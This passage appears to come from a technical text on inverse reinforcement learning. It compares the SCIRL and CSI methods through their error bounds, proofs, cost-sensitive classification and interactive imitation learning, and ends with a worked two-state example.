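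But a classifier can beat guessing only with suitable features. The large-margin classifier in their tests penalises large weights and any failure of the expert's action to win by the required margin. If it is trained on the lorry example alone, with top speed as the only feature, the best fit is a weight of exactly zero, because any positive weight increases the lead of holding speed over steering left and any negative weight does the same for braking. SCIRL would then return the zero reward. The reply of Klein and colleagues is therefore sound for features that can explain the expert's choices, and a high classification error is a warning sign that they cannot.

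Klein and colleagues also correctly describe their bound as scale-invariant. Doubling the weights doubles the expert's loss, $\bar\varepsilon_Q$, and $\|\hat R\|_\infty$, but doesn't change the classification error. If the reward is not zero everywhere, it can therefore be scaled so that $\|\hat R\|_\infty = 1$, and the bound then limits the expert's loss relative to the largest reward.

Adding a constant to the reward changes the bound but not the expert's loss. For example, adding 100 to the reward in every state raises all values equally, but it also increases $\|\hat R\|_\infty$ and therefore the right-hand side. A small change to the proof fixes this. The misclassification step uses only the difference between two average values, which is at most $(\max \hat R - \min \hat R)/(1-\gamma)$, so $\max \hat R - \min \hat R$ can replace $2\|\hat R\|_\infty$ in the theorem. It is never larger,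 and for a reward that runs from 0 to 1 it halves the second term.

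## Classification followed by regression: reading a reward off the scores

SCIRL requires a classifier with a linear score function and an estimate of the expert's feature expectation for every action in every demonstrated state. CSI, which requires neither, first trains an ordinary classifier and then accounts for the dynamics through regression, which predicts a number from an input. Klein and colleagues point out that users can choose from many existing supervised learning methods for both steps.

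### Inverting the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation normally serves to compute action values from a reward, but it also works in the other direction. If $Q^*_R$ is the optimal action value for a reward $R$, then moving one term across the equals sign gives

$$R(s,a) = Q^*_R(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*_R(s',a').$$

The learner does not know the expert's action values, so CSI puts the classifier's score $q$ in their place. Write $m(s) = \max_a q(s,a)$ for the top score in a state, which is the score of the action the classifier picks there. The reward implied by the scores is then

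$$R_C(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,m(s').$$

This formula still contains the transition probabilities, which the learner usually does not know either. But each recorded transition from $s_j$ to $s_j'$ under action $a_j$ gives a sample of the implied reward:

$$\hat r_j = q(s_j,a_j) - \gamma\, m(s_j').$$

Take the driver closing on the lorry, where the classifier gave steering left a score of 2.1 and braking 1.4. Suppose steering left always leads to a state with a top score of 2.0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every sample for steering left is $2.1 - 1.8 = 0.3$. Suppose braking is equally likely to lead to a state with a top score of 1.6 or one with 2.0. The samples for braking are then −0.04 and −0.40, and the implied reward for braking is their average, −0.22.

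The whole procedure has three steps:

1. Train a score-based classifier on the expert's pairs $(s_i,\pi_E(s_i))$ and keep its score function $q$.
2. Take a second set of transitions $(s_j,a_j,s_j')$, which should include actions the expert would not take, and compute $\hat r_j$ for each.
3. Train a regressor to predict $\hat r_j$ from $(s_j,a_j)$, and return its prediction function as the reward $\hat R$.

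The second set can come from any driver, including one who acts at random. LSTD-μ can also use such data, but it needs to know what the expert would do in each next state. CSI uses the classifier's choice instead, so nobody has to ask the expert.

The regressor averages out the noise in the samples and fills in the reward for state-action pairs missing from the data. Averaging works because each sample is an unbiased estimate of the implied reward, as Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014) note in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*. A regressor that minimises squared error estimates this average, whereas minimising absolute error gives an estimate of the median, which can differ from the average when the same action has several possible outcomes.

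In Klein's account, CSI never estimates the transition probabilities. It uses the next states in the data in place of the sum over $s'$, and the regressor predicts the reward directly. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead describes the regression step as a way to estimate the transition probabilities.

### The classifier's policy is optimal for the implied reward

Moving the last term of the definition of $R_C$ back across the equals sign gives

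$$q(s,a) = R_C(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}q(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the reward $R_C$, and it has only one solution, so the score function is the optimal action-value function for $R_C$. The classifier acts greedily on its scores, so its policy is optimal for $R_C$, and the top score $m(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$.

This argument holds for any classifier, however inaccurate. If a badly trained classifier steers off the road in every state, steering off the road is optimal for the reward its scores imply. Only the classification error connects that reward to the expert.

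It also follows that the optimal policy for the learned reward is the classifier's policy if the regressor reproduces $R_C$ exactly, the dynamics stay the same, and no two actions tie for the top score. In that case, behaviour cloning would have produced the same driving.

Splitting the implied reward into two parts shows what the transitions contribute:

$$R_C(s,a) = \big[q(s,a) - m(s)\big] + \big[m(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,m(s')\big].$$

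The first bracket is zero for the classifier's action and negative for an action with a lower score, such as −0.7 for braking behind the lorry. The second bracket is a shaping term with the potential $f = -m$, so it does not affect which policies are optimal. It contains all the information about the dynamics. Someone who only wanted a reward that makes the classifier's policy optimal under the present dynamics could return the first bracket and skip the regression. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which introduces GenPQR, similarly shows that when experts vary their actions at random, the logarithms of their action probabilities already form a reward that explains their behaviour.

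In an extreme case, the classifier gives the expert's action a score of 1 in every state and every other action 0. The top score is then 1 everywhere, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the implied reward is 0.1 for copying the expert and −0.9 for doing anything else. This reward makes copying optimal under any dynamics. A driver who follows it still brakes at the old distance after the brakes have worn out, so the reward lacks the main advantage that Piot and colleagues see in learning one.

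Scores that vary sensibly from state to state can do better. If they equal the expert's true action values, the inverted Bellman equation returns the true reward. But training a classifier only to pick the right action does not push its scores toward those values. Even a change of scale that leaves every decision the same can change the reward. Suppose a classifier outputs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 for two actions in one state, and 0.9 and 0.05 in another. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.85, so a mistake in the second state counts for just under three times as much as one in the first. Taking logarithms changes the gaps to 0.69 and 2.89, which raises that ratio to about four. The two versions have the same classification error, but they imply rewards that differ by more than shaping.

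In practice the regressor never reproduces $R_C$ exactly. A regressor with few features may smooth over the classifier's erratic choices where there are no demonstrations, and the resulting policy may be better than the classifier's. The theorem for CSI counts every departure from $R_C$ as an error, even one that improves the policy.

### The theorem

Like SCIRL's theorem, the theorem for CSI bounds the expert's loss under the learned reward. It uses the same classification error $\varepsilon_C$ and two new quantities. One is the score range, the largest difference between two scores in the same state:

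$$\Delta q = \max_s\Big[\max_a q(s,a) - \min_a q(s,a)\Big].$$

The other is the regression error. For a policy $\pi$, take the absolute gap between the implied reward and the regressor's reward for the action that $\pi$ picks, and average it over the states the expert visits. The regression error is the largest value this average can have for any policy:

$$\varepsilon_R = \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big|R_C(s,\pi(s)) - \hat R(s,\pi(s))\big|.$$

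A policy can choose its action in each state independently, so the worst policy picks the action with the largest gap everywhere. The regression error is therefore the same as

$$\varepsilon_R = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\Big[\max_a\big|R_C(s,a) - \hat R(s,a)\big|\Big].$$

The theorem in Klein's thesis is then

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^*_{\hat R}(s) - V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R}(s)\big] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_C\,\Delta q + \varepsilon_R\,(1 + C_{\pi^*})\Big),$$

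where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for $\hat R$ and $C_{\pi^*}$ is its concentration coefficient. If several policies are optimal for $\hat R$, the theorem holds for each of them, so one can use the smallest coefficient.

Regressors usually minimise an average squared error, while $\varepsilon_R$ depends on the worst action in each state. The two are close if the training data cover the actions well. If the states come from $\rho_E$ and all actions are equally frequent, $\varepsilon_R$ is at most $\sqrt{|A|}$ times the root-mean-square error against $R_C$, or about 2.2 times for the motorway's five actions. If some action appears in only one of a hundred samples, the factor can rise to 10. If the data contain only the expert's actions, a small training error does not bound $\varepsilon_R$, and Klein warns that the regressor may then give a higher reward to an action the expert did not take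 than to the expert's own. He and his co-authors therefore add artificial samples, a step the theorem does not cover.

### The proof

Klein credits the proof to Piot, who found it before the group had a guarantee for SCIRL. Write $V^E_R$ for the expert's value under a reward $R$, and $V^C_R$ for the value of the classifier's policy. Adding and subtracting values under the implied reward splits the expert's loss into three parts:

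$$V^{\pi^*}_{\hat R} - V^E_{\hat R} = \underbrace{V^{\pi^*}_{\hat R} - V^{\pi^*}_{R_C}}_{\text{regression, optimal policy}} + \underbrace{V^{\pi^*}_{R_C} - V^E_{R_C}}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{V^E_{R_C} - V^E_{\hat R}}_{\text{regression, expert}}.$$

**The regression parts.** Both compare the value of one policy under two rewards. A policy visits the same states whichever reward we use to judge it, so the difference in value is the discounted sum of the differences in reward along its route. Let $e_\pi(s)$ be the absolute gap between $R_C$ and $\hat R$ for the action $\pi(s)$. By the definition of $C_\pi$,

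$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V^\pi_{R_C} - V^\pi_{\hat R}\big]\Big| \le \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\rho_E^\top P_\pi^{\,t}\,e_\pi \le \frac{C_\pi}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[e_\pi] \le \frac{C_\pi}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R.$$

The expert's own coefficient is 1, so the two regression parts together contribute at most $\varepsilon_R(1+C_{\pi^*})/(1-\gamma)$.

The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for $\hat R$ but perhaps not for $R_C$. The classifier's policy $\pi_C$ is optimal for $R_C$, so replacing $\pi^*$ with $\pi_C$ cannot decrease the classification part. We then need to bound $V^C_{R_C} - V^E_{R_C}$.

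The value of the classifier's policy under $R_C$ is simply the top score, $q(s,\pi_C(s))$. The expert's value under $R_C$ has no such simple form, because $R_C$ subtracts the score of the classifier's next action, and the expert may take a different one. Piot's device is an auxiliary reward that subtracts the score of the expert's next action:

$$\bar R(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,q(s',\pi_E(s')).$$

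Under $\bar R$ the expert's value is the score of the expert's own action, $V^E_{\bar R}(s) = q(s,\pi_E(s))$, since this satisfies the expert's Bellman equation. We can now split the classification part in two:

$$V^C_{R_C} - V^E_{R_C} = \big(V^C_{R_C} - V^E_{\bar R}\big) + \big(V^E_{\bar R} - V^E_{R_C}\big).$$

Let $g(s) = q(s,\pi_C(s)) - q(s,\pi_E(s))$ be the score gap between the classifier's action and the expert's. The gap is never negative, and it is zero wherever the two actions agree. The first bracket equals $g$.

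The second bracket compares the expert's value under two rewards. They differ by the discounted expected gap in the next state:

$$\bar R(s,a) - R_C(s,a) = \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,g(s').$$

Following the expert adds up these differences along the expert's route. Because one more step of expert driving leaves $\rho_E$ unchanged, the average gap is the same at every step, and the sum comes to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V^E_{\bar R} - V^E_{R_C}\big] = \sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g] = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g].$$

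Adding the two brackets gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V^C_{R_C} - V^E_{R_C}\big] = \Big(1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[g].$$

The gap is at most $\Delta q$ and is nonzero only where the classifier and the expert disagree, which happens with probability $\varepsilon_C$. The classification part is therefore at most $\varepsilon_C\Delta q/(1-\gamma)$, which completes the proof.

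The regression parts leave some slack. If the regressor's reward is too high by the same amount everywhere, the optimal policy and the expert gain equally, so the expert's loss does not change, but $\varepsilon_R$ counts the whole amount twice or more. We can remove this slack by subtracting from $\hat R$ the constant that minimizes $\varepsilon_R$ before applying the theorem. The split also shows that regression errors can increase the expert's loss only when the reward is too high for the actions of $\pi^*$ or too low for the expert's actions.

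### When both errors are zero

Klein states as a corollary that if the classifier and the regressor are perfect, and the expert spends some time in every state, then the expert's policy is the only optimal policy for $\hat R$. With no classification error, the classifier's policy is the same as the expert's. With no regression error, $\hat R$ equals $R_C$ for every state and action, and the classifier's policy is optimal for $R_C$. The expert must spend some time in every state because errors in states the expert never visits do not affect averages over $\rho_E$.

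As with SCIRL, uniqueness also requires the expert's action to have the strictly highest score in every state, which Klein's proof assumes. In CSI, the user can arrange this by adding a small bonus to the score of whichever action the classifier picks, which breaks all ties without changing any decision. This is not possible in SCIRL, because its scores must be weighted sums of the feature expectations.

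If the classifier is clearly more accurate than guessing, $R_C$ cannot be zero, by the same reasoning as for SCIRL. But even if $R_C$ is informative, the regressor may return a nearly constant reward if it heavily penalizes large coefficients or if its features do not distinguish between actions. The expert's loss under that reward is close to zero, so only a large regression error would reveal the problem.

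### Comparing the two guarantees

Klein writes that CSI has the same type of guarantee as SCIRL and is simpler to use because its components are standard. Their bounds differ in several respects.

| | SCIRL | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the classification error | $2\gamma\lVert\hat R\rVert_\infty C_f/(1-\gamma)^2$ | $\Delta q/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Other error | $\bar\varepsilon_Q$, in the expert's action values | $\varepsilon_R$, in the reward for one step |
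| Factor on the other error | $C_f/(1-\gamma)$ | $(1+C_{\pi^*})/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Classifier | Linear in the expert's feature expectations | Any classifier with a score function |
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum of chosen features | Whatever the regressor can represent |
| Where the dynamics come in | Before classification | After classification |

The **concentration coefficient** multiplies both errors in SCIRL's bound but only the regression error in CSI's. The bounds differ because the two methods' scores stand for different things. SCIRL's scores estimate the expert's action values, so its proof has to add up one-step gains over the states the optimal policy visits. CSI's scores are the optimal action values for $R_C$. They measure how much less each of the expert's actions is worth than the best action, so the proof adds up these losses over the states the expert visits, where the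 coefficient is 1. If the classifier is wrong on the hard shoulder, SCIRL's bound may multiply that mistake by about 900, but CSI's does not.

CSI's bound appears to have one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on the classification error where SCIRL's has two, but Klein points out that the score range $\Delta q$ may hide the second. The scores are optimal action values for $R_C$, so $\Delta q$ can be as large as the range of $R_C$ (its highest value minus its lowest) divided by $1-\gamma$. Whether it is that large depends on the classifier. For example, if the expert's action always scores 1 and the others 0, both ranges are 1 and there is no hidden factor.

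Suppose instead that the scores equal the action values in a simulator that gives a reward of 1 per step and ends the drive at the first collision. At $\gamma = 0.9$, safe driving has value 10 and an action that ends the drive after one step has value 1. The score range is then 9, while the reward range is still 1.

This also determines how accurate the classifier must be for the theorem to give an informative bound. With perfect regression, the expert's loss can never exceed the range of $R_C$ divided by $1-\gamma$, so the bound improves on this limit if $\varepsilon_C$ is below the reward range divided by the score range. For the classifier with scores of 1 and 0, any error rate below 100 per cent is enough. In the simulator with collisions, the classifier must err in fewer than one state in nine, the same threshold as SCIRL's at $\gamma = 0.9$ with exact feature expectations and a coefficient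 of 1. Scores that merely reward copying give the easiest threshold to meet, while scores that reflect long-term consequences weaken the bound.

Klein has good reason to expect the regression error to be easier to control than SCIRL's $\bar\varepsilon_Q$. Errors in an action value accumulate over all future steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that is wrong by 0.1 at every step makes an action value wrong by 1. The regressor predicts only one step's reward, from samples whose noise comes from a single transition. Standard regression theory applies directly to these samples if they are independent of each other and of the data that trained the classifier. But both errors depend on the worst actions in each state, so both methods need data on actions that the expert avoids.

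The symbol $\varepsilon_C$ stands for the classification error of both CSI's and SCIRL's classifiers, but Klein warns against treating the two errors as equal. Klein calls CSI's classifier myopic because it lacks the feature expectations that let SCIRL's classifier generalize from one motorway situation to others. With few demonstrations, CSI's error may be much higher than SCIRL's, which can outweigh the better constants in CSI's bound.

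CSI has the advantage when the reward features are unsuitable. If top speed is the only feature, SCIRL's classifier cannot learn the move past the lorry, but CSI's can learn it easily because it can use its own features. If CSI's regressor also has only top speed as a feature, it cannot reproduce the implied reward, and $\varepsilon_R$ measures the resulting error. A more flexible regressor removes this error too, but the reward may then be harder to interpret and may amount to little more than a list of the actions to copy.

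### A coefficient known only afterwards

CSI's bound uses the coefficient of a single policy. Piot and colleagues restate SCIRL's bound in the same way, so this difference comes more from how the published theorems are stated than from the methods.

Computing $C_{\pi^*}$ requires running CSI, solving the control problem for $\hat R$ and knowing how often the resulting policy visits each state, so a user cannot use the bound to decide in advance how much data to collect. For a bound beforehand, Klein suggests taking the largest $C_\pi$ over all policies, but this may be no smaller than $C_f$. In the hard-shoulder example, both are about 900. Even with a perfect classifier, the bound then improves on the trivial limit only if the regression error is below about 1/900 of the reward's range.

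The coefficient stays near 1 only if $\pi^*$ visits the same states as the expert, and agreeing with the expert on most decisions does not guarantee this. Suppose $\pi^*$ copies the expert except in one situation, which arises with a probability of 1 per cent at each step. In that situation, it pulls onto the hard shoulder and stays there, while the expert spends a thousandth of the time on the shoulder. The two policies agree in 99 of every 100 states on the expert's route, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the coefficient is about 80.

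Regression errors can cause this kind of departure. There is probably little data from the hard shoulder, so the regressor may overestimate the reward there. Because $\pi^*$ maximises the learned reward, it heads for states where that reward is overestimated, and the coefficient and the error it multiplies rise together.

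## Weighting mistakes by what they cost

The published bounds for SCIRL and CSI give every classification error the largest possible weight. For CSI that weight is the score range $\Delta q$, the widest gap between two scores in any single state. If one action in one state steers the car into a barrier, its very low score can raise the weight of every mistake on the motorway, even if the classifier never picks that action. The bound then gives overtaking a second too early the same weight as a crash.

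Cost-sensitive classification assigns each wrong label its own cost. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the simplest setting, in which each training example is an input $x$ with a known cost $c(a)$ for every action $a$, and the aim is to find a policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected cost $\mathbb{E}[c(\pi(x))]$. Minimizing the number of errors is the special case in which the right label has cost 0 and every other label has cost 1.

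The label with the lowest expected cost is not always the most likely one. Suppose an object on the road is a plastic bag with probability 0.9 and a rock with probability 0.1. Braking for a bag has a cost of 1, hitting a rock has a cost of 50, and the right reaction has a cost of 0. Driving on has an expected cost of 5 and braking only 0.9, so the driver should brake even though the object is probably a bag. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) quotes Charles Elkan, who in 2001 called this the essence of cost-sensitive decisions.

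Cost sensitivity enters both CSI and SCIRL through the loss function that trains the classifier. Neither method requires the user to supply a weight for each mistake, and the proofs of both theorems already contain such weights. The C in CSI stands for "cascaded", not "cost-sensitive".

### Sharper bounds from the published proofs

CSI's proof works with the gap $g(s)$ between the score of the classifier's action and the score of the expert's. The average gap over the expert's states is a cost-weighted error:

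$$\bar g = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[q(s,\pi_C(s)) - q(s,\pi_E(s))\big].$$

The weight of a mistake is the score of the classifier's action minus the score of the expert's, so confusing two actions with nearly equal scores adds almost nothing to the error.

Klein bounds the classification part of the expert's loss by $\bar g/(1-\gamma)$ and then replaces $\bar g$ with the larger quantity $\varepsilon_C\Delta q$. Without that replacement, the same proof gives

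$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V^*_{\hat R} - V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R}\big] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar g + \varepsilon_R\,(1+C_{\pi^*})\Big).$$

This bound is never looser than the published one. It is exact when the regressor is perfect, because the expert's loss under the implied reward $R_C$ then equals $\bar g/(1-\gamma)$.

The proof for SCIRL allows a similar step. Its central quantity is the Bellman residual $b(s)$, the most the expert could gain by changing one action. The scores are now estimates of the expert's action values, $q = Q^E + \varepsilon_Q$. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest true value in state $s$. Then

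$$\begin{aligned} b(s) &= Q^E(s,a^*) - Q^E(s,\pi_E(s)) \\ &= \big[q(s,a^*) - q(s,\pi_E(s))\big] + \big[\varepsilon_Q(s,\pi_E(s)) - \varepsilon_Q(s,a^*)\big] \\ &\le g(s) + \max_a\varepsilon_Q(s,a) - \min_a\varepsilon_Q(s,a). \end{aligned}$$

The last line holds because no action scores higher than the classifier's. Averaging over the expert's states and inserting the result into the first half of the proof by Klein and colleagues gives

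$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[V^*_{\hat R} - V^{\pi_E}_{\hat R}\big] \le \frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\big(\bar g + \bar\varepsilon_Q\big).$$

Unlike CSI's, this bound is not always an improvement. The published proof weights each mistake by the difference in true action values, $Q^E(s,\pi_C(s)) - Q^E(s,\pi_E(s))$, then replaces that difference with its largest possible size. Keeping the difference would give a bound that is never looser than the published one, but computing it requires the true action values. The version with $\bar g$ uses estimated values instead, which adds the estimation error a second time in states where the classifier is wrong. It can therefore exceed the published bound, by at most $C_f\,\bar\varepsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$. With exact feature expectations, it never exceeds the published bound.

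A user can estimate $\bar g$ from demonstrations held back from training, since it depends only on the scores and the expert's actions. The sampling error grows with the score range $\Delta q$. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 400 independent held-out states, the true average is at most $0.061\,\Delta q$ above the measured one, with 95 per cent confidence. States from a single drive are not independent, so they would justify less confidence.

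### The large-margin loss

In their motorway tests, Klein and colleagues trained SCIRL's classifier by minimising

$$J(\theta) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \ell(s) = \max_a\big[q(s,a) + L(s,a)\big] - q(s,\pi_E(s)),$$

where $q(s,a) = \theta^\top\hat\mu^E(s,a)$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The margin function $L$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. The loss in a state is zero only if the expert's action beats all the others by at least 1. Training proceeds by subgradient descent, a form of gradient descent for functions with kinks. Each step moves the weights towards the feature expectation of the expert's action and away from that of the action with the highest sum of score and margin.

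This loss controls the cost-weighted error. The maximum over actions is at least the value for the classifier's own choice, so

$$\ell(s) \ge q(s,\pi_C(s)) + L(s,\pi_C(s)) - q(s,\pi_E(s)) = g(s) + \mathbb{1}[\pi_C(s)\ne\pi_E(s)],$$
$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\ell(s)] \ge \bar g + \varepsilon_C.$$

Training therefore lowers a quantity that is at least as large as the classification term in the sharper bound. The argument doesn't require linear scores, so it also covers CSI if its classifier trains on this loss. The argument does require the loss to be low on new states as well as on the training sample.

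In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022), Li and Zhang warn that if no available classifier matches the expert, minimising a smooth substitute for the error count can give a very different classifier from minimising the count itself. This matters less for SCIRL and CSI than for methods whose guarantees depend only on the error count, because with SCIRL and CSI a classifier that makes more but smaller errors can have a better guarantee.

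### Why the margin is needed

If we drop the margin and minimise $\bar g$ directly, training can reduce $\bar g$ without improving any decision, because the weights on mistakes come from the scores themselves. For example, halving every score halves $\bar g$. Under the zero reward, all scores are equal, so $\bar g$ is exactly zero however the classifier breaks ties.

The margin prevents this by fixing a scale. When all weights are zero, every wrong action still has a margin of 1, so the loss is 1 in every state, even if the classifier breaks every tie in the expert's favour. Any weights that bring $J$ below 1 are therefore better than the zero reward.

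With unsuitable features, training can still return the zero reward, as in the lorry example with top speed as the only feature. For any direction $\theta$, the expert's lead in a training state is the score of the expert's action minus the highest score among the other actions. If the lead averaged over the training states is positive for some $\theta$, a small step from zero in that direction brings $J$ below 1, its value at zero. If no $\theta$ has a positive average lead, every non-zero $\theta$ has $J$ above 1, and training returns the zero reward. The outcome depends only on the data and the features, because $\lambda$ can shrink the weights but cannot make them zero when some direction has a positive average lead.

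The margin also affects which non-zero reward is learned. In the lorry example with all three features, the true weights gave steering left a score of 7.30 and steering right 7.25. The classifier is correct and its cost-weighted error is zero, but the lead is only 0.05, so the large-margin loss is 0.95, barely lower than the loss for the zero reward. Doubling the penalty for a collision and quadrupling the one for leaving the road gives steering left a lead of at least 1.2 over every alternative, which reduces the loss to zero. Unless $\lambda$ is fairly large, the training objective on this state is therefore lower for these harsher penalties than for the true ones, although the expert's choice gives no reason to favour them. *Misaligned by Design* makes a related criticism of ordinary classifiers, arguing that methods that build the costs of choices into training conflate learning with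 choosing and distort one of them. This distortion is more serious when the scores are meant to reveal a reward.

Klein and colleagues allow any margin function that is lowest for the expert's action. If the designer chooses $L(s,a)$ to measure how serious each mistake is, the same derivation gives $\mathbb{E}[\ell] \ge \bar g + \mathbb{E}[L(s,\pi_C(s))]$, and training pushes down the expected severity of the classifier's mistakes. The designer could set the margin at 10 for steering towards a barrier and at 1 for other mistakes. SCIRL would then be fully cost-sensitive, but the designer would need to know in advance part of what the learned reward is supposed to show.

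### Maximum margin planning

Klein and colleagues took this form of the loss from Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, who used prices of this kind to learn rewards for mobile robots. The decision problems that their classifier labels are maps with features for each location, and each label is a policy or a path. Let $z$ list how often a policy uses each state-action pair, $F$ hold the features of those pairs, and $l$ hold a price for each pair. The loss on one map is

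$$\max_z\big[w^\top F z + l^\top z\big] - w^\top F z_E,$$

where $z_E$ describes the demonstrated path. Each wrong policy has its own price, $l^\top z$, which may count the locations it visits that the teacher avoided. The demonstrated path must beat very bad routes by a wide margin and near misses by a narrow one. Ratliff and colleagues note that their bound on the learner's cumulative loss would be much weaker with a flat price for every wrong path, and would grow with the size of the map.

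The maximum in this loss runs over every policy for the map, rather than over five actions as in SCIRL's. Computing it means solving the decision problem with the mistake weights added to the current reward, for every map at each training step. With 100 maps and 1,000 steps, that is 100,000 planning problems. This was practical for Ratliff and colleagues because fast route planners exist for maps. After training on one demonstrated path on a satellite image, their planner followed roads on a new stretch of terrain. After training on a different path, it kept to the cover of trees.

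Ratliff and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to predict the robot's next move from the same data. It was typically right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly, and its loss on new terrain was much larger than that of maximum margin planning. They had trouble finding good features for the classifier, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it. Still, a path consists of many moves, and you can't tell from the per-move accuracy which mistakes ruin the route.

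### Prices from an expert

Training cannot shrink the weights on mistakes when those weights come from outside the classifier. In interactive imitation learning, where the learner can consult the expert while it practises, the expert supplies them. An influential method called DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and trains on the answers. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out a weakness of counting disagreements with the expert. A learner on a cliff road might drive over the edge immediately, because an expert who is already falling just goes straight on and is easy to imitate.

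In AggreVaTe, the learner follows its current policy until a random step and tries an action, and then the expert takes over until the end. The algorithm records the total cost from that step on as the cost of that action in that state. It then trains a cost-sensitive classifier on all the costs recorded so far and repeats the process with the new policy. After many rounds, the learner's total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $T$ times the average excess action cost of the best available policy on the collected data.

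These costs are calculated as if the expert will finish the drive. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between cliffs, which only the expert can manage, and a longer safe one. The short road has the lower cost when the expert drives, so the learner takes it and eventually falls off. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows more generally that if no policy available to the learner equals the expert's, access to the expert's action values cannot improve the statistical guarantees.

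Theorists often separate collecting the costs of actions from the computation by assuming a cost-sensitive oracle, a subroutine that takes a list of states with a cost for each action and returns the policy with the lowest average cost. Li and Zhang's 2022 work builds imitation algorithms on such an oracle and allows two choices of costs. The first is the expert's advantages, which measure how much each action adds to the expert's expected cost. The second assigns a constant $\mu$ to every action other than the expert's, where $\mu$ is the most that a single deviation can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) uses the constant, so its oracle only has to minimise the number of errors. Replacing the advantages with $\mu$ loses the same kind of information as replacing $\bar g$ with $\varepsilon_C\Delta q$.

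In inverse reinforcement learning, nobody observes the rewards. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that this makes it unclear how to estimate the expert values that AggreVaTe needs. Their algorithm, OVI, asks the expert only for actions. It assumes that the expert's action-value function belongs to a known class and looks for a policy that does well even when its mistakes are weighted by the least favourable function in that class. In their tests, OVI outperformed behaviour cloning and DAgger, especially when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

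The weights on mistakes can also come from a learned reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) start the learner in states from the expert's demonstrations, where it takes a random action and then follows its current policy. In a step separate from classification, the algorithm compares the learner's trajectories with the expert's and selects the reward under which the expert most outperforms the learner. It then uses this reward to score the recorded actions and trains the next policy by cost-sensitive classification.

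For classifiers that label single states with actions, no published method seems to fit the reward itself using externally supplied weights for mistakes. There may be little demand for one, because the natural weights are the expert's action values, and anyone who had those for every action could compute the reward directly by inverting the Bellman equation.

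## Both methods worked by hand on a two-state problem

In a problem with only two states, we can compute every quantity in the two theorems exactly, including those a user could never measure, and compare each bound with the actual loss.

### The problem and its values

The problem has two states, A and B, and the agent has two actions, left and right. From either state, left leads to A with probability 0.9 and to B otherwise, while right leads to B with probability 0.9 and to A otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A.

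The expert always goes right. Each step puts it in B with probability 0.9, so it spends 90 per cent of its time in B and 10 per cent in A. It earns 0.9 per step on average, and its average value is $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$.

Going right always leads to a next state with an expected value of 9, because that state follows the expert's own distribution. The expert's value is therefore $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ in A and $1 + 8.1 = 9.1$ in B. Going left leads to a next state with an expected value of $0.9 \times 8.1 + 0.1 \times 9.1 = 8.2$, which discounting reduces to 7.38. The expert's action values are:

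| State | Share of the expert's time | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7.38 | 8.10 |
| B | 90% | 8.38 | 9.10 |

Right beats left by 0.72 in both states, so the expert is optimal.

For SCIRL's concentration coefficient, the worst case is a policy that goes left. It is in A with probability 0.9 after one step, nine times the expert's share, and no policy can exceed that ratio at any later step. At the start the ratio is 1, so

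$$C_f = 0.1 \times \big(1 + 9 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots)\big) = 0.1 \times (1 + 81) = 8.2.$$

### SCIRL without error

Suppose SCIRL has a single reward feature, equal to 1 in B and 0 in A. The expert's feature expectation is then the expected discounted number of visits to B, which the table lists. With a weight $\theta$ on this feature, the action right scores $0.72\,\theta$ higher than left in both states. Any positive weight therefore gives a perfect classifier. The bound and the expert's loss are both zero.

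If A has a feature of its own, the lead becomes $0.72\,(\theta_B - \theta_A)$. SCIRL thus accepts any reward that favours B, whether by 100 or by 0.01. This ambiguity is harmless here because, with two states, all rewards that depend only on the state and favour B agree up to scale and an added constant. In larger problems, the rewards SCIRL accepts may differ in other ways.

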